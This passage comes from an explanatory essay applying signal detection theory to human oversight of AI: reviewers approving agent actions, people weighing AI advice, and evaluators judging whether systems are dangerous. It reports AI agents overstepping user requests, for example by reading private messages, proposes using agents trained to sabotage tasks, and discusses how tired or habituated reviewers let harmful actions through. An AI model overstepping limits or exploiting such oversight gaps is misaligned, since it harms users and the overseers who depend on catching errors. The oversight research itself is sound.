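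The effect of the prompts' wording is better evidence of a problem. The message on flagged images was either "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely". Some participants saw messages only on flagged images, and others also saw a message such as "Cancer Absent" on the rest. The prompts were equally accurate in all four versions, so the optimal difference in criterion between flagged and unflagged images was the same. Yet people changed their criterion more when the message was definite and when every image had one. They had not been told how accurate the prompts were, and may have taken the wording as a clue to their accuracy.

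The version of the prompt with the fewest misses displayed "Cancer Present" and appeared only on flagged images. False alarms did not differ significantly between versions. Whether prompts help radiologists overall is a separate question. Patterson and Kunar cite a large 2015 study by Lehman and colleagues that found no improvement in mammogram screening with an earlier generation of computer aids.

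### What has helped

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007 to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, but they also increased false alarms.

Becker and colleagues spread the extra targets throughout the task instead. In their first experiment, they added 50 "probe" displays to 250 ordinary displays. Every probe had a target and was followed by feedback, while 10% of the ordinary displays had a target. People found more of the targets in the ordinary displays, with no significant change in false alarms. In the eye-tracking experiment, probes raised the hit rate on ordinary displays from 68.0% to 75.6%. The share of targets that people never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, but they were no better at recognising the ones they did look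 at.

This suggests that probes directed people's search more than they changed the criterion for judging an item. The benefit depended on what the probes showed, since people got no better at finding Os when every probe contained a T. A final experiment indicated that probes work by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone is not enough.

Probes could in principle also correct the criterion, because people's stronger response to base rates could make up for their weak response to payoffs. The screener in the earlier example, who missed 48% of weapons, would use roughly the best criterion if weapons seemed to be in about 11% of bags instead of 1%. Many countries already require airports to use a similar system, which inserts false images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance. In mammography, though, *Comparing Breast Screening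 Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

Becker and colleagues list many remedies that failed to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including making people wait before answering, splitting the display in two and showing searchers which areas they had not looked at. Asking people to pick the item that most resembled a target eliminated the effect. But this method flags an item in every bag, and when people in another experiment then had to say whether the item was a target, the effect returned.

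The correction key cut misses of rare tools from 27% to 10%, a larger improvement than probes produced, though in a different task. Giving people predictive values when they set alarms reduced the average loss from 11.8 to 8.7 points per product in Botzer's first experiment and from 12.8 to 7.5 in the second. Feedback based on the ideal observer's answers improved responses to payoffs in the laboratory and might also help in training.

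Designers could also have the system set the threshold. In a 1998 study by Lehto and colleagues, people who set their own thresholds moved them in the wrong direction about 30% of the time, but still did nearly as well as people whose system set the optimal threshold automatically. The gain from automatic thresholds could have been larger in Botzer's first experiment. The sensor's hit and false-alarm rates imply a d′ of about 2.45, so with optimal thresholds, students who always followed the light would have lost only about 5 points per product.

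Correcting the average threshold would have produced less than half of that gain. If everyone in the predictive-values group had used the group's average thresholds and always followed the light, they would have lost about 5.7 points per product instead of 8.7. Much of the difference probably arose because thresholds varied widely and students overruled the light on about 5% to 10% of products. Setting the threshold automatically would prevent the variation, but people could still overrule the light.

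## Would people judging whether an AI system is dangerous under-adjust too?

No published study appears to have tested this directly. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure how well people catch an AI system's mistakes, but none sets the base rates and payoffs, calculates the best criterion and compares people's criteria with it. The nearest evidence comes from studies of people who approve or block the actions of AI agents (programs that send messages, edit files or spend money for a user) and of people who decide whether to follow AI advice.

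When people judge AI systems, the signal is a dangerous system or an unsafe action, and "yes" means flagging or blocking it. An evaluator with a strict criterion needs strong evidence before saying "yes", and is therefore lenient toward AI systems.

### Oversight as signal detection

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue for analysing this kind of work with signal detection theory. Laws and ethical guidelines call for effective human oversight of AI in high-risk settings, and Langer and colleagues argue that oversight can't be effective unless people reliably detect errors, including inaccurate and unfair outputs. People may fail because their sensitivity is low or because their criterion is too strict, and features of the task, the system and the person can affect either. Clearer evidence should raise sensitivity but may do little to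 correct the criterion.

Langer and colleagues also point out that evaluators must choose a standard of fairness before they can count hits and false alarms for unfairness. The same problem applies to danger, since two evaluators who agree about what a system does may disagree about whether it is dangerous.

Companies can easily measure the share of actions or outputs that reviewers approve, but that share doesn't show where reviewers set their criterion. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on the code fell by 22%. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality. Suppose a reviewer always approves 70% of sound code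 and 10% of flawed code. If the share of flawed code fell from 70% to 46%, that reviewer's approval rate would rise by about the same amount with no change in criterion. An ideal reviewer would loosen their criterion as flaws became rarer, so their approval rate would rise even more.

Approval settings can mislead too. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users of a coding agent turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

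### People who approve an agent's actions

Two experiments report enough data to estimate a criterion. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each approved or denied 12 requests from an AI agent, half of which were unsafe. One group saw an ordinary prompt with a short description of the action. Another saw the user's original instructions, the agent's earlier steps and a statement of what the action would do overall.

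In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. In one condition, 34 people decided on every action. The table gives the results for the three groups, with the sensitivity and criteria that the pooled rates imply.

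| | Hossain, ordinary prompt | Hossain, fullest prompt | Yan, every action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe or unrequested actions | 50% | 50% | 39% |
| Of these, approved | 55% | 24% | 40% |
| Other actions approved | 92% | 86% | 94% |
| All actions approved | 73% | 55% | 73% |
| d′ | 1.26 | 1.77 | 1.81 |
| Criterion | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.66 |
| Beta | 2.6 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Optimal beta if both errors cost the same | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |

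The first and last groups approved the same share of actions, although one let through 55% of the bad ones and the other 40%.

All three groups had stricter criteria for blocking requests than equal costs would justify, and the gap is larger if approving an unsafe action is worse than blocking a safe one, because the optimum is then lower. This isn't good evidence of under-adjustment, though. The beta of 2.6 with the ordinary prompt would be optimal for someone who thought that 28% of requests were unsafe, and few people would expect half of an agent's requests to be unsafe. Also, two thirds of the unsafe requests were unsafe only because of earlier steps, which the ordinary prompt didn't show. Reviewers who see nothing wrong with such a request will approve it whatever their criterion, and the usual formulas will then make that criterion look too strict, as they do for searchers who give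 up early.

People may also have disagreed with the researchers about which actions were errors. In Yan's experiment, 30 of the 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. The researchers counted the call as an error because nobody had asked for it, but many users might welcome it.

Yan's experiment also tests the effect of base rates, though Yan did not design it to. In a second condition, a model approved eight of the legitimate actions itself and referred the remaining ten actions to the user. Seven of those ten went beyond the user's request, so 70% of the prompts were for bad actions instead of 39%. An ideal observer would have lowered ln β by 1.3 and blocked more of the seven. People blocked slightly fewer, 54% compared with 60%, though the difference may be due to chance. They had little opportunity to learn that most of the referred actions were bad, and may have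 assumed that a model's involvement made everything safer. The result suggests that people don't automatically treat a referral as a warning.

### People who take advice from AI

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, came closest to comparing people with an optimum. They reanalysed ten datasets covering more than 41,000 decisions on topics such as skin cancer, faked videos and false headlines. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. Treating correct advice as the signal and accepting it as a "yes" gives a d′ of only 0.43 and a criterion of 0.63.

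The AI was right in about 62% of disagreements, so the criterion that maximizes accuracy is about −1.1, which means accepting nearly all of the advice. Under-adjustment alone would have left people's criterion between neutral and this optimum, but it was on the other side of neutral, toward rejecting advice. People were right in about 52% of the disagreements and would have been right in about 62% if they had always accepted the advice. These figures pool very different tasks, and the calculation treats all errors as equally costly. Still, people seem to have relied too heavily on their own first impressions, as Kantner's participants did in the memory experiment.

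*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) measured people's decision criteria but did not calculate the optimal criterion. Its 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, some with the help of an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's recommendations lowered people's criteria by 0.19 to 0.34 without significantly changing their accuracy. Knowledge of the task predicted sensitivity but not the criterion. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias and recommend designs that keep people's standards of evidence stable. But the baseline criterion was very strict, at about 1.16, so the shift moved people towards neutral. Whether it harmed them depends on how common the themes were and how much each error mattered, and a reviewer's criterion should stay stable only while the base rate and the importance of each error stay the same.

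There is less evidence on error costs. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025), 52 people diagnosed an invented disease in computer-generated creatures, with advice from an AI that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. The disease was mild and the bonus small for some participants, while for others the disease was life-threatening and the bonus three times as large. People facing higher stakes took longer but followed the AI's wrong advice more often. The study's measures combine misses and false alarms, so they can't show whether people became more willing to diagnose the disease. It is also unclear which way people should have shifted, because the life-threatening version came with an invasive treatment, which made false alarms worse too.

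People respond to consequences they can see. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, simulated safety audits in which participants rated how well an AI had found the people in pictures of railway lines. How close the people were to the tracks influenced the ratings most, even though participants had been told that the AI could not take this into account. Participants rated the AI on a scale rather than deciding whether to accept or reject it, so the study doesn't measure their decision criterion.

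### A hypothetical case

As an invented example, suppose that 1% of AI systems submitted for evaluation are dangerous, and that releasing a dangerous one does 1,000 times as much harm as holding back a safe one. Correct decisions do no harm, and the evaluator has a d′ of 2.

The odds against danger are 99 to 1, so the optimal beta is 99/1,000, or about 0.10, and the optimal criterion is −1.16. The evaluator should flag a system unless the evidence is at least ten times as probable for a safe system as for a dangerous one.

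Now suppose the evaluator makes 75% of the shift for the base rate and 35% of the shift for the costs, roughly what people did in the laboratory with ratios of 3 to 1:

ln β = 0.75 × ln(99) − 0.35 × ln(1,000) = 3.45 − 2.42 = 1.03

Beta is then about 2.8 and the criterion 0.51, which is stricter than neutral although the optimum is well on the lenient side. The table compares this evaluator with three others. Losses are averages per system, in units of one false alarm.

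| Evaluator | Criterion | Dangerous systems missed | Safe systems flagged | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | −1.16 | 1.6% | 56% | 0.71 |
| Half the shift for both | −0.58 | 5.7% | 34% | 0.91 |
| Neutral | 0 | 16% | 16% | 1.74 |
| 75% for base rate, 35% for costs | 0.51 | 31% | 6.5% | 3.20 |

The uneven adjuster does much worse than someone who ignores both the base rate and the costs. Flagging every system without looking at any would do better than either, with a loss of 0.99. An evaluator who under-adjusts equally for both the base rate and the costs always sets a criterion between the neutral and optimal ones, and so always does better than neutral.

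With these base rates and costs, the criterion lands on the wrong side of neutral whenever the fraction for base rates is more than 1.5 times the fraction for costs, and here it is 2.1 times. With the same fractions and base rate, the criterion would land on the wrong side whenever a miss was between 99 and about 19,000 times as costly as a false alarm.

With different numbers, the same reviewer can raise too many alarms instead of too few. Suppose an agent asks permission to change files that the user has backed up. Again, 1% of requests are harmful, but approving a harmful request is only twice as bad as blocking a harmless one, since the user can restore the file. The optimal criterion is 1.95, and the reviewer would use 1.60. Out of 10,000 requests, the reviewer would block 73, of which 46 are harmless, while an ideal reviewer would block 33, of which 16 are harmless. The reviewer's errors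 would do only about 5% more harm than the ideal reviewer's, while a neutral criterion would lead to almost nine times as much harm as the ideal. When 1% of cases are dangerous, these fractions produce too many alarms only if a miss is less than about six times as bad as a false alarm.

The flat top of the gain curve is less reassuring when misses do so much harm. In the first case, an evaluator who makes half of each shift still achieves about four fifths of the possible reduction in loss, much as with milder odds. But among 10,000 systems, 100 of them dangerous, that evaluator would release about six dangerous systems instead of one or two, and raise about 2,200 fewer false alarms. The average loss rises by 27%, while the number of dangerous systems released more than triples. The uneven adjuster is far from the flat part of the curve and would release 31 dangerous systems.

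### Reasons to expect the same error

Evaluators would face several of the conditions in which people respond poorly to the consequences of errors. Dangerous systems may be rare, and evaluators usually have to imagine the harm such a system would do, whereas a delayed launch is immediate and visible. The railway study suggests that visibility matters, since people responded strongly to danger they could see in the picture.

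Experience would do little to correct them. Someone who evaluated 50 systems in the hypothetical case would have about a 60% chance of never seeing a dangerous one. Feedback might even make matters worse, because an evaluator with a neutral criterion would make about 100 false alarms for every miss. Anyone trying to make fewer mistakes would therefore require more evidence before calling a system dangerous. Feedback similarly raised the miss rate of Kantner's participants on patrols with few suspicious people.

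The evaluator's own payoffs may also differ from the official ones. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that operators may not override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out that the system was right. Careful checking also takes effort, and *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) shows formally that a person may do best to accept an AI's answer, even when their own would be more accurate, if the gain in accuracy isn't worth the work. How closely the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) watched agents depended partly on time and fatigue. Someone who approves a request for such reasons isn't under-adjusting by their own payoffs, but the organisation relying on them will see the same misses as if they were.

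### Reasons to doubt it

Participants in the laboratory tasks made hundreds of judgments, each within seconds. A decision about whether to release an AI system might take weeks, and the people making it can write down the base rate and how bad each kind of error would be, then calculate where to set their criterion. Much of the under-adjustment in the laboratory might come from habits of rapid responding, criteria that vary between trials, or learning that stops too soon. These need not affect a considered decision.

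Deliberation doesn't guarantee that people respond better to costs, though. Higher stakes made Johnson's participants slower but no more accurate. Botzer's engineering students could take their time setting an alarm's threshold, yet they moved it only about a third as far as the costs required.

Committees could help or hurt, depending on how they vote. Suppose three uneven adjusters from the hypothetical case judge each system independently. If two of them must agree before a system is flagged, they miss 23% of dangerous systems and the loss is 2.34, still worse than for one evaluator with a neutral criterion. If any one of them can flag a system, they miss 3% and the loss is 0.49, better than for a single ideal evaluator. Both figures are optimistic, because real committee members see the same evidence and influence one another. When most members would miss a target, a majority vote makes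 things worse. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found this among people labelling images. In one study where only 10% of the images contained the target, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and the majority vote missed more than a typical individual did.

An organisation's written rules also amount to a criterion. A company that requires one worrying test result before it delays a launch has a more lenient criterion than one that requires three, even if their staff are equally cautious. Mumpower and McClelland (2014), in *A signal detection theory analysis of racial and ethnic disproportionality*, analysed the US child welfare system this way, estimating accuracy and bias for whole agencies instead of individual social workers.

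The hypothetical case is weakest in applying fractions measured at 3 to 1 to odds of 99 to 1 and costs of 1,000 to 1. The base-rate fraction has some support at more extreme odds, since Fleck and Mitroff's searchers adjusted for about three quarters of a 49-fold change. The cost fraction has less support, since the early observers' most extreme payoff ratio was only 25 to 1. People might also treat a possible catastrophe as a different kind of consideration. If the cost fraction rose to 0.5, the evaluator's criterion in the example would be almost exactly neutral, and above 0.5 it would be on the correct side.

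### Disagreement about the inputs

An evaluator whose criterion looks too strict may be assuming a different base rate or different payoffs. The uneven adjuster's beta of 2.8 would be optimal for someone who thought a miss was 35 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of 1,000 times, or for someone who accepted the 1,000-to-1 ratio but thought that only one system in 2,800 was dangerous. All three would make the same decisions.

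In the laboratory, the experimenter announces the odds and pays the rewards, but nobody can do that for advanced AI systems. Past systems may be a poor guide to how often new ones are dangerous, and people disagree about how bad the worst outcomes would be and how much harm a delay would do. When d′ is 2, a tenfold disagreement about either the odds of danger or the payoff ratio moves the optimal criterion by 1.15 standard deviations, which is the full distance from neutral to the optimum in the hypothetical case. Reasonable disagreement about these inputs could therefore shift the optimum by as much as the error that researchers want to measure.

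### How to measure it

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) say that checklists are a simple way to assess whether human oversight complies with the EU's AI Act but may be ineffective, while testing people across many settings takes a lot of resources. One online proposal, *Can we trust the judge*, would use signal detection theory to model the people who judge debates between AI systems. A test of under-adjustment also needs a known optimum and a way to separate the evaluator's beliefs from their use of those beliefs.

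Researchers could prepare records of AI agents at work, some from agents they had deliberately trained to sabotage tasks and some from ordinary agents, so that the right answer was known. A pilot study would adjust the difficulty to give a d′ of about 2. Professional AI evaluators would then judge 100 records in each of four conditions:

| Dangerous agents | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Optimal beta | Optimal criterion | Criterion with fractions of 0.75 and 0.35 |
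|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 1 | 9 | 1.10 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 9 | 0.11 | −1.10 | −0.38 |
| 10% | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.44 |

The first condition measures each person's constant bias, which researchers would subtract from the other results. The second and third call for equal shifts in opposite directions, which allows a fair comparison of base rates and costs. In the last condition, the two shifts cancel out. Evaluators who fell equally short on both would stay at neutral, while those who fell short unevenly would need stronger evidence to call an agent dangerous and would miss about 29% of the dangerous agents instead of 16%.

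The evaluators' pay should depend on both misses and false alarms. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that without a limit or penalty on false alarms, a checker could catch every error by rejecting everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which gives the standard formula for optimal beta for people who check AI-assisted work, similarly warns that if a test counts only hits, it rewards people for being suspicious.

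After each record, evaluators would also estimate the probability that the agent was dangerous. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the break-even probability is 10%. An evaluator who estimates 30% and still approves the agent has therefore given too little weight to misses. If the same evaluator had estimated 5%, approval would follow from the estimate, and researchers would need to find out how the evaluator had arrived at it. Evaluators should also say what they think the base rate is outside the experiment and how bad each error is there, so that researchers could compare their real decisions with the optimum for their own numbers as well as for the official ones.

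With only ten dangerous agents in some conditions, the estimate of one evaluator's criterion would have a standard error of about 0.25 from sampling error alone. Averaging over 40 evaluators would reduce this to about 0.04, which is small enough to detect the predicted shift of 0.44. At five minutes a record, each evaluator would need about 33 hours.

Other groups could show whether the reasons for doubt hold up. One could discuss each record in panels of three, and another could write down a threshold in advance. A third could judge records with one kind of error penalized 100 times as heavily as the other, to test whether people still make the same fraction of the shift that the payoffs warrant when the stakes are higher.

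### Letting a calculation set the threshold

If evaluators can estimate probabilities, an organisation doesn't need them to choose a criterion. It can flag every system whose probability of being dangerous exceeds:

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for calling a system dangerous is a probability of about 0.1%. Setting the threshold by this calculation would remove evaluators' uneven response to how bad each error is, since they would no longer have to weigh the errors themselves. It would also keep the criterion the same across evaluators and from day to day, and would force the organisation to state how much worse it thinks a miss is.

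The calculation can't determine how bad each kind of error would be, and it still needs an accurate probability that the system is dangerous. Someone who underuses the base rate will get that probability wrong, and few people have practice in telling a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance. An evaluator who dislikes the decision can also lower the estimate until the system passes, or managers can overrule a decision to flag it.

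It wouldn't improve sensitivity either, and might reduce it. In the hypothetical case, the optimal threshold flags 57% of all systems, nearly all of them safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more of an agent's actions to a person can make oversight less safe, because a tired reviewer starts to approve everything. In 80 of the 290 reports examined in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), users had let the agent act without asking them, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. If the extra work lowered the evaluators' d′ from 2 to 1.5, the smallest possible loss would rise from 0.71 to 0.89, not much better than the 0.99 from flagging every system without examining it.
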